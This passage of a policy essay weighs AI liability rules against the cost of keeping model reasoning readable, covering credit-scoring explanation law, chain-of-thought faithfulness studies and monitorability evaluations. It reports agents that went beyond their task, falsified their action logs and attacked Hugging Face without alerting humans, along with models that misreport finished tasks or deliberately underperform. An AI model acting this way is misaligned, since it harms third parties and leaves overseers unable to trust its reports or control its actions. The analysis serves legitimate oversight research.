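Other proposals avoid that question by starting from the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that resembles a serious crime or clearly violates reasonable safety expectations. A judge might go further and require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. The rule applies whether or not the model's reasoning is readable, so a developer gains from readable reasoning only if it helps to show that care.

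Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that AI developers are best placed to foresee harm but have the least incentive to look for it. Rane proposes legal presumptions that developers could rebut by publishing studies of their model's behaviour and having independent testers examine it under realistic conditions. This would reward developers for looking for harm, and the evidence would depend less on whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. But a developer could still rebut the presumptions with an opaque model that tested well.

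### Companies that can't pay

A penalty can't take more than a company has. In the example, the harm is $10 billion, so a developer worth $1 billion can lose at most a tenth of the damages. With the presumption in force and monitoring that halves the risk, the opaque design costs this developer $9 million in expected liability, while the legible one costs $2.5 million in expected liability plus the $20 million tax. It therefore chooses the opaque design. It would choose the legible one only if it were worth more than about $3.1 billion.

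Even the largest companies could cause more harm than they could pay for. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that liability gives a company no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds the company's value. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms. Court cases can take years or even decades. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $90 million in damages due in ten years counts as only about $35 million today. The company pays most of the monitorability tax much sooner, as it builds and runs the model.

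Insurance can help a small company pay victims, but it may weaken the incentive to choose a legible design. If an insurer charges the same premium for both designs, the company saves nothing by choosing the legible one. If the insurer charges $90 million for the opaque design and $25 million for the legible one, the original incentive returns. To set different premiums, the insurer must know which models are legible and whether anyone reads their reasoning. It also needs claims data, and there is hardly any for rare disasters.

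The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear company's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. A cap makes payment more certain, but it also gives a developer near the limit less incentive to prevent larger disasters. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball suggests pooled insurance as a long-term option. He doubts that liability alone does much to reduce extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

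### Developer or deployer?

The formula assumes that the company that chooses the design also pays for the harm, but often it doesn't. A hospital might be liable for a wrong diagnosis while another company decides how the model reasons. The developer would then pay for readability only if the hospital and other customers were willing to pay more for it. They might be, since a hospital that can't see the model's reasoning may have little evidence to defend itself with. As Failure First notes, a customer can't hand over reasoning that the developer keeps hidden, although a claimant could try to subpoena the developer.

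*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an expert, such as a doctor, decides whether to use an AI tool and whether to spend effort checking its answer. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the expert can't observe directly. Making the expert liable gives them the right incentives to check, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the tool's accuracy. In this model, expert liability makes sense only when it leads the expert to check and the checking matters enough. As the technology improves, checking can become unnecessary, and it may then be better to make the developer liable.

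They also find that when people get better at supervising AI, the developer may invest too little in accuracy. Their model does not include chain of thought, but readable reasoning would presumably make checking easier, so it could have the same effect. A law that rewarded readable models and left all liability with the doctor might produce tools that are easier to check but more often wrong.

### Would strict liability for everyone work better?

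A simpler rule would apply strict liability to every developer, with no special treatment for opacity. This works well in theory, because if victims always recovered their losses (s = 1 for both designs), the company would accept a tax of up to (p_O − p_L) × D, exactly the value of the harm that monitoring prevents. In the example that is $50 million, so this rule avoids the presumption's overshoot. Judges wouldn't have to decide which systems are opaque, and a company with a better safeguard than readable reasoning could use that instead.

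The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI because of harms that no known precaution could have prevented. Weil argues that in negligence cases, courts examine whether a company was careful in what it did, and so miss the possibility that it shouldn't have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless, as they do when a company sells a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

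Ramakrishnan's main objection is that AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their products. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse such questions, even though most people ask them for good reasons. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would deal with this by subsidising activities that benefit the public. But with a general subsidy, the developer would still be better off if its model refused to answer. Ramakrishnan thinks that a subsidy precise enough to change this would be very hard to run.

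The prospect of bankruptcy weakens strict liability further. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, but the release that risks the larger disaster is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it a reason, because a jury might excuse a company that took more care. An opacity penalty would remove that reason if a careful company couldn't rebut the presumption in practice.

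Strict liability doesn't remove the problem of evidence either, since the victim must still prove which system caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log who used it and how. If it publishes the model's weights (the values needed to run a copy), a hacker can use the model privately, and the victims may never find out which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability can therefore reward publishing the weights, the riskier form of release, whereas under negligence a jury could hold that choice against the company.

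Unreadable reasoning could have a similar effect if it hid the model's part in an accident. Suppose that, under strict liability, claimants win 90% of cases against the legible design but only 40% against the opaque one. If monitoring halves the harm but adds a $20 million tax to the legible design, that design costs the company $65 million and the opaque one costs $40 million. The company would still choose the opaque design unless the court also held the missing evidence against it.

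## Have legal demands for reasons changed the models that firms use?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so consumer credit is a good place to see how firms respond when the law makes inscrutable models awkward to use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to reasons, and Regulation B, its implementing rule, requires those reasons to be specific. Under the rule's text, as reproduced by BankersOnline, a lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell applicants that their score was too low.

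A lender that breaks these rules must pay for any losses it caused. Courts can add punitive damages, but the Act caps them at $10,000 for an individual and, in a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. These sums are very small for a large bank, but the duty applies to every refusal, so a bank that turns down 100,000 people a year needs 100,000 sets of reasons. An AI developer may go years before an accident leads a court to examine its records.

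### How a scorecard produces reasons

For decades, lenders mostly used scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. For example, an applicant might need 200 points and get 170.

| Factor | This applicant | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Debt compared with income | 35 | 60 | 62 |
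| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| Time at current address | 45 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 245 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. If the lender compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, the main reason is debt (25 points short), followed by payment record (10 points short). If it compares the applicant with everyone who applied, the main reason is a short credit history (40 points short), followed by debt (27 points short). Both letters would be lawful, though they give different main reasons and the model is simple enough to check by hand. Neither letter tells the applicant how to pass, since someone who gained the 25 points for debt would reach 195 and be refused again.

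The commentary requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. They can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. They don't have to list every factor either, since the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can therefore use a model that nobody fully understands and still comply, as long as it can work out which inputs counted most against the applicant.

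### What lenders built instead

That is harder with machine learning because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model gives a typical borrower a 5% risk of default. High debt alone would raise this to 9%, a short credit history alone would raise it to 7%, and both together would raise it to 17%. If we add the debt first, it accounts for 4 of the 12 extra percentage points and the credit history for 8. If we add the credit history first, it accounts for 2 and the debt for 10.

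One popular solution, from game theory, is to average over every possible order. In this example, the resulting Shapley values are 7 points for debt and 5 for credit history. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has decided. The lender keeps its complex model and gets a ranked list of reasons for the letter, but the applicant never learns that the combination of the two was the problem.

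Other firms changed the model. In 2018 Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, introduced NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring. Its engineers constrained the network so that each input could push the score in only one direction, which let it generate the reasons that lenders must disclose. This is one of the clearest cases of a disclosure duty influencing the design of a neural network.

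Engineers call such a limit a monotonicity constraint. A constraint on debt, for example, prevents a model from treating an applicant as safer because they owe more. Koklev (2025) measured how much these constraints reduce accuracy in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* The study compared gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, trained with and without constraints on the same data. It covered five public datasets and three popular software libraries.

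The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who later defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repays. The Brier score measures the error in the predicted probabilities, which matters to lenders that use these probabilities to set interest rates. The figures below are averages across the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score (error) |
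|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

On the two largest datasets, which look most like a big lender's business, the constraints barely reduced performance. The German dataset had only 300 test cases, too few to tell a small loss from a small gain. The loss was large only on the bankruptcy data, which contained 64 financial measures whose relationship with bankruptcy may not always run in one direction.

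The constraints also have to be right. When Koklev deliberately reversed them in one of the libraries, so that more debt could only make an applicant look safer, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Lenders can avoid this because they already know that debt and missed payments should make an applicant look riskier.

Constraints rule out absurd reasons, such as refusing someone because their income was too high, but a constrained model is still a large collection of trees that nobody could follow by hand. Requiring full transparency may lead to worse results. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared simple, fully transparent lending models with complex ones that a regulator checks using purpose-built explanation tools. The complex models were better for both the lender and the regulator. In their theory, this holds as long as the lender's interests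 don't differ too much from the regulator's and the best model is complex enough. The tools also have to target the source of the conflict, such as racial disparities or the refusal of too many creditworthy people.

### Are the explanations accurate?

Whether lenders can reliably explain a complex model's refusals seems to depend on the explanation tool. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested open-source tools and products from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, even for complex models, but no tool was best at everything, and lenders had to choose and use them with care.

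In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied several popular explanation methods to the same models, including one trained on the German credit data, and found that the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. Some disagreement is harmless, as the scorecard example shows, because the methods may be measuring slightly different things. But a lender can pick the method that gives the reasons that suit it, and outright manipulation is also possible.

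### How much of this did the law cause?

Koklev writes that legal demands for explanations create strong incentives to use more interpretable models. That is plausible, but the study measures what such models cost, not how many lenders adopted them. Lenders used scorecards before they had a duty to give reasons, so the law didn't cause their initial adoption and at most slowed their replacement.

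Comparing fraud detection with credit scoring in the same industry gives some support to the idea that legal demands for reasons changed firms' models. Card companies began using neural networks to detect fraud in the early 1990s, when the software company HNC launched its Falcon system. They don't have to give customers the specific reasons for blocking a suspicious payment that a rejected borrower gets. Lenders used much the same kind of data for credit scoring but kept using scorecards for far longer. The law doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because fraudsters constantly change their methods, which makes a flexible model more useful against them.

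In 2021, regulators asked banks how they used machine learning. Some banks feared that the questions would lead to rules that stifled models that are hard to explain, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, though banks have an obvious interest in saying this.

### The guidance has become weaker

In 2022 the CFPB published a circular on complex algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the circular applied the duty to lenders that use AI in any part of a credit decision. A second circular in 2023 dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for their letters. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

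Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to reflect the factors that the lender actually scored, with no exception for a model too complicated to explain. The circulars probably mattered more for the pressure they put on firms. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) observes that the withdrawn guidance had shaped business practices and risk modelling simply by existing. The CFPB has said that the withdrawal may not be final, and NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can keep using the documents in court.

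Under guidance from 2011, federal regulators also expected banks to document their models and have people who hadn't built them check the work. An unreadable model is harder to check, so this put some pressure on the model's design as well as on the letter to the applicant. Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the new version contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

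The new guidance leaves out AI agents and generative AI, including the large language models discussed in earlier sections. It still applies to other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A gradient-boosted credit model is therefore covered, but a language model that reads loan applications is not, even though language models are the hardest to explain.

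The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework covers credit decisions and acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. But explainability is only one of the risk factors it lists, and it creates no new requirements. Banks may follow it anyway, because they typically comply closely with such nonbinding guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

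Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's AI guidance for banks does nothing about models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal, so the audits would be the bigger change.

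From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to tell customers when they use AI, show them all the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This should help people whose files contain errors, but it puts little pressure on banks to change the design of their models, because a bank can list a model's inputs without knowing what the model did with them.

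### Does liability redirect invention or stop it?

A duty to give reasons is fairly mild. The best evidence on how larger legal risks affect what companies invent comes from manufacturing and medicine.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Where expected liability costs were low or moderate, firms facing higher costs spent more on research, mostly to improve products rather than manufacturing processes. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm in the study, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The firms differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a study of a sudden change in the law.

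Medical implants provided such a shock. Around 1990, a jaw implant made by a small company called Vitek began to fail in large numbers of patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers. Companies like DuPont earned very little from implants, and some stopped selling materials to implant makers.

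*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this shock. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the polymers themselves did not change significantly, which suggests that the suppliers kept inventing but avoided selling to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded most suppliers of implant materials from these lawsuits.

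In another case, fear of harm seems to have steered invention towards safety. In late 2009, newspapers reported that American hospitals had exposed patients to excessive radiation during CT scans. Galasso and Luo (2021) studied the aftermath in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, using patents and the products that the Food and Drug Administration cleared for sale. Compared with other devices, there were more new products for radiation scanners and more inventions that reduced the danger. The reports changed how risky the scanners seemed to buyers, so the study isn't a direct test of liability law.

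The companies in these two cases had different options. Scanner manufacturers could lower the dose, and scanners were their main business. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer because another company had designed it. DuPont could also leave the implant market at almost no cost.

### Would frontier developers respond like lenders?

An AI developer controls its model's design, as the scanner manufacturers did, but its position in any one regulated market may be more like DuPont's. If the developer of the insulin pump's model earns only a tiny share of its revenue from pumps, it can try to avoid lawsuits by forbidding pump manufacturers to use the model, and leave the model's reasoning as it is. Diabetics would then lose a useful product or get one with a worse model. A penalty that covered chatbots and coding agents would be much harder to avoid by withdrawing from the market.

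The credit market also suggests that firms supply what the text of a law requires. Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the main factors behind a decision, and they found ways to do this, often without giving up complex models. If a law required AI developers to give only the main reasons for a model's action, they could presumably comply with a short summary written by another model. The EU's courts have required somewhat more in credit cases, though perhaps not enough to force firms to redesign their models.

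Lenders had several advantages that frontier developers lack. The models in Koklev's study used between 8 and 64 facts about each borrower, and for most of the important ones, experts could say in advance whether they should count for or against the borrower. Nobody could write such a list for a language model, which might be asked to do tasks as different as fixing a database and interpreting a blood test. A credit model also makes the same decision repeatedly, and within a few years the lender knows which borrowers defaulted. The lender can train a constrained model cheaply and compare its accuracy with the unconstrained model's on old loans. A frontier developer might have to train a second very expensive model to make that comparison.

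Most importantly, lenders had a simple substitute that was almost as good. In the previous section's formula, their t was close to zero, at least on large datasets, so a duty backed by modest damages could be enough to make them choose the substitute. The same duty would have little effect on a developer whose opaque design was far cheaper or more capable.

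## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model writes its chain of thought before answering and draws on it for the answer, so the chain of thought ought to be a better guide to the real reasons than the post-hoc explanations that lenders attach to complex credit models. How much better depends largely on whether the model needed to write anything down to do the task.

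### What happens when researchers plant a reason

Researchers can't list a model's real reasons, but they can add one and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In hint experiments like the one with the Stanford professor, they look at cases where the model changes its answer to the hinted option. The hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this method to show that models often left such cues out of their explanations.

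Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests. Some hints were innocent, such as an expert's opinion or a visual pattern that marked one of the options. Others gave the model a chance to cheat, for instance by exploiting the way its answers would be graded. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the results. When a hint changed the answer, the CoT mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful CoTs were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit the hints more, their CoTs mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

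Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, some released as recently as early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The CoT acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these, depending on the model, with ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash lowest and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale highest. A model's size mattered less than its family and how its developer had trained it. The CoTs least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion (53.9%).

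The results depend on how researchers mark the text, so Young's higher figures don't prove that newer models are more open than the ones Chen's team tested. For example, researchers could disagree about whether a CoT containing "the professor says A, but let me check" acknowledges the hint's influence. Young had earlier applied three marking methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the deference hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

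The omissions also follow a pattern. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An investigator therefore can't measure one rate of omission and correct for it in every case.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Suppose someone asks a model whether one river is longer than another, then swaps the rivers and asks again. If the model answers yes both times, one answer must be wrong, yet the model may give plausible arguments about sources and tributaries for each. A reader who saw only one of the two CoTs would have no reason to doubt it.

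### When the model has to write it down

These experiments test the CoT under unfavorable conditions, because copying an answer from a hint takes almost no work and the model doesn't need to write about it. In 2025, METR researchers argued in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* that the CoT remains informative when a task is hard enough to require it. Emmons and colleagues argue the same from their earlier experiments, in which models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks.

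Suppose the hint is a coded message that takes ten steps of arithmetic to turn into a letter, rather than "the answer is C". A model that can't do all ten steps internally must write them out to use the hint, and anyone who reads the CoT will see it decoding the message. The same should apply to serious misconduct that takes long planning, such as breaking into a well-defended network. However, the argument covers only the steps, so a model that must write out how to get past a firewall doesn't have to include its reason for doing so.

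Reasoning models are also significantly more likely to mention the cues that influenced them than older chatbots were when told to think step by step. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found this across several types of cue. A likely reason, given by Korbak and colleagues, is that an older chatbot's reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Developers of reasoning models mostly try to keep that pressure off the CoT.

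### Does reading the reasoning help a monitor?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, and *Monitoring Monitorability* sets out the method. A monitor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, reads a model's output and predicts one fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The evaluations measure how well a monitor can make these predictions (monitorability), not whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer (faithfulness).

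The score is the true-positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor catches) times the true-negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 200 runs. The monitor catches 16 of the 20 and clears 162 of the other 180, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The monitor in the example is right in 178 of 200 runs, or 89%, while one that never flagged cheating would be right in 90%. OpenAI's score gives the second monitor zero. The score also stays the same if the model starts to cheat more or less often, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates.

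A monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms. In the example, 18 of the monitor's 34 alarms are false. If the model cheated in only one run in 1,000, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case of cheating, and its score would still be 0.72. OpenAI expects fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in its tests, but a regulator who saw only the score couldn't tell how likely an alarm was to be correct.

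To grade the monitor, the researchers need to know what the model did without relying on the CoT. Sometimes the result is enough. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes every check, the model must have tampered with the checks. For some mathematics and physics problems, experts listed the known routes to a solution, and the monitor has to find one of them in the text. Other tests change the prompt, as the hint experiments do, but mostly with more realistic material. For example, a model diagnoses a patient with or without seeing the patient's own guess, or gives financial advice with or without a stored note of the user's gender.

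Changing the prompt can show that a hint influences a model's answers, but not which answers it influenced. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives an example in which a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. Out of 100 answers with the hint, 85 match it, and the hint must have produced at least 60 of those. Nobody can tell which ones, because the model would sometimes have picked that option anyway. The researchers therefore give the monitor full marks for catching real cases if it detects the hint's influence in at least 60 of the 85.

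Monitors given only the chain of thought did far better in almost every setting than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors given all of these generally did best. This is strong evidence that a developer who gives up readable reasoning loses something useful. However, the comparison used only OpenAI's models as monitors, which may have made the company's own products look better. The models it covered also came before GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor.

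The monitors' failures fit the argument about difficulty. In most of the tests of misconduct, the researchers examined the cases that the monitors seemed to have missed and found only errors in their own labels. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't finish because a tool was broken or a picture was missing. Some models claimed to have finished anyway, a kind of lie that takes no planning, and their CoT showed no sign of it. Monitors also did very badly at spotting flattery when a model judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong.

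Investigators can learn more from a model by questioning it afterwards. OpenAI found that follow-ups such as "Did you do something sketchy?" improved monitoring, mainly because of the CoT the model wrote before it replied. The reply alone helped less. Young found a similar gap using a simple keyword search, a looser test than the one behind the main results. About 87.5% of the CoTs acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers users see. A court that orders disclosure of only the answers would miss most of these admissions.

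Even a carefully designed monitorability score can mislead. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a flaw in OpenAI's original method, which kept every question on which a change to the prompt seemed to have an effect. With only 30 runs of each version of a question, about half of the changes that did nothing looked effective by chance. On a test of whether models deliberately underperform, this flaw had made monitorability appear to fall during training. The corrected method showed that the model had almost stopped deliberately underperforming, which left too few valid cases to score. A law that fined developers for a falling score could therefore have penalised this developer when its model's behaviour had improved.

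### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an approach that takes fewer resources. They ask another AI model to grade each CoT on their legibility scale and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A CoT in the wrong language can get full marks for coverage and none for legibility, while a clear paragraph that announces a plan but skips the calculation would get full marks only for legibility and none for coverage.

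To check the grader, the researchers damaged good CoTs. Scrambling the text lowered its legibility score, and removing an important step lowered its coverage score. They then graded five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Legibility scores ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage scores ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

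DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, although its CoTs had mentioned the hints only 39% of the time in Anthropic's experiment. These results are compatible, since a CoT can contain a complete and valid route to an answer that the model chose because of a hint. A developer could therefore pass a legal test based on legibility and coverage with a model whose CoTs regularly omit what influenced its answers.

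The researchers also graded only correct answers, because a model that struggles with a problem tends to write confused reasoning and they wanted to measure openness separately from ability. That works for comparing designs, but lawsuits are usually about wrong answers. A model with near-perfect scores might still produce a muddled CoT when it gives someone the wrong dose.

### Reading the reasoning after a real attack

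The largest test of CoT as evidence came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw CoT, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, where each task was to break into a program and retrieve a secret code, or flag, but some of the tasks were impossible.

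Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task, yet hundreds of them went on to attack another company. This would have been puzzling from their actions alone, but their CoTs explain it. They had read the paper about the test and expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so they went looking for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, according to METR's analysis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the route, so the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores.

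The text also showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It then decided to continue. Very few considered alerting a human, and none tried.

In some transcripts, the reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". The agent's reasoning confirms that it did this deliberately. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying their action records but showed little interest in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but the agents may not have expected the scorer to read it. Agents that expected an investigator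 to read their reasoning might behave differently.

METR could check the agents' reasoning against more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, comparing what an agent wrote privately with what it then posted. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and decided to ask the others first. Its request appeared on the board, another agent vetoed it, and the first agent's CoT recorded the veto. A single CoT from one session would be much harder to check.

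The investigation was also expensive. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. An injured patient's lawyer could hardly afford an investigation like this. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. METR found that the AI readers made mistakes and that their reports tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One report described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change's innocent-sounding label was deceptive. METR didn't check the analysis of motives in detail, so the figure of 97 is uncertain. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty raw excerpts of the reasoning.

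OpenAI also used CoT monitors to examine the model's training. It found that unauthorised communication between agents and complex forms of cheating had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Such records could matter more in a negligence case than the reasoning from the day of the attack, because they help show what the company could have discovered in time. However, OpenAI was searching with hindsight, using monitors it had improved to look for exactly these behaviours.

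### What could a court or regulator conclude?

In the insulin pump example, the model wrote "this is four times the usual dose". To show that the developer could have prevented the injury, the patient needs to prove only that those words appeared before the pump acted and that a reasonable monitor would have caught them, whether or not they reflect the model's inner workings. To prove why the model chose the dose, the patient needs a faithful CoT. A developer who wants to blame the dose on a meal that the patient entered twice needs one too.

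Experts could test the developer's explanation by running the model again. If it gives the large dose in 90 of 100 runs with the duplicate meal and in 5 of 100 without it, the duplicate accounts for at least 85 of the 90. That doesn't prove what happened on the day, but American civil courts normally ask only what is more likely than not. Experts could run the same test on an opaque model, though without a CoT they would have to guess which input to change. They would also need access to the model. METR couldn't question the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

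A CoT that omits a factor is much weaker evidence about that factor's influence than one that cites it. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 loans, and the applicant's nationality influenced 100 of the refusals. Suppose also that the CoT wrongly cites nationality in 1% of the other 900. The table shows how likely it is that nationality influenced a particular refusal, depending on how often the CoT cites such influences when they are present. Before anyone reads the CoT, the chance is 10%.

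| How often the CoT admits a real influence | Chance of influence if the CoT admits it | Chance of influence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 9.9% |
| 25% | 74% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

If a model admits what influenced it only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the hint experiments, a clean CoT barely changes the odds that the bank discriminated. The bank couldn't fairly use it to show that it hadn't, or give it to the applicant as the procedure "actually applied" under the EU court's ruling on credit checks. If the rate were 90%, a clean CoT would be good evidence for the bank. But a rate measured on exam questions may not hold for loan decisions.

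A regulator is better placed than a court to find the right rate, because it can test the model on thousands of applications that differ only in nationality. The test would reveal discrimination even if the model's reasoning was unreadable, and comparing the results with the CoTs would show how far to trust the CoTs on this subject. The regulator could infer little from the rate about other kinds of misconduct, because nationality can influence a decision even if the model writes no reasoning, while an attack that takes hundreds of steps is much harder to carry out without writing down a plan.

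## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning in readable text?

How large a penalty has to be depends on the monitorability tax. That tax was close to zero for lenders with large datasets, but a frontier developer would have to give up whatever a model could gain by reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Nobody can measure that gain directly until someone builds a leading model that reasons this way, but researchers have tried the approach on smaller models.

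### Why words are a narrow channel

Each time a model writes a token, it reduces a large internal state to one choice from its vocabulary. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* compares how much information the two can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The internal state consists of thousands of numbers. If there are 5,000 of them, of 16 bits each, the state has room for 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as the token.

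This comparison exaggerates the loss. Much of the state may be irrelevant to the next step, and when a model generates a later token, it can still use many of the numbers it computed for earlier ones, though only the token itself returns to the first layer.

Writing also forces a model to commit to one option. If it is planning a route and can't yet tell whether left or right is better, its internal state can represent both, but the next word has to be one or the other. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off in which commitment makes precise calculation possible but risks early mistakes. A model that has written "17" continues from exactly 17, while an internal approximation of 17 might drift over many steps.

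### Feeding the internal state back in

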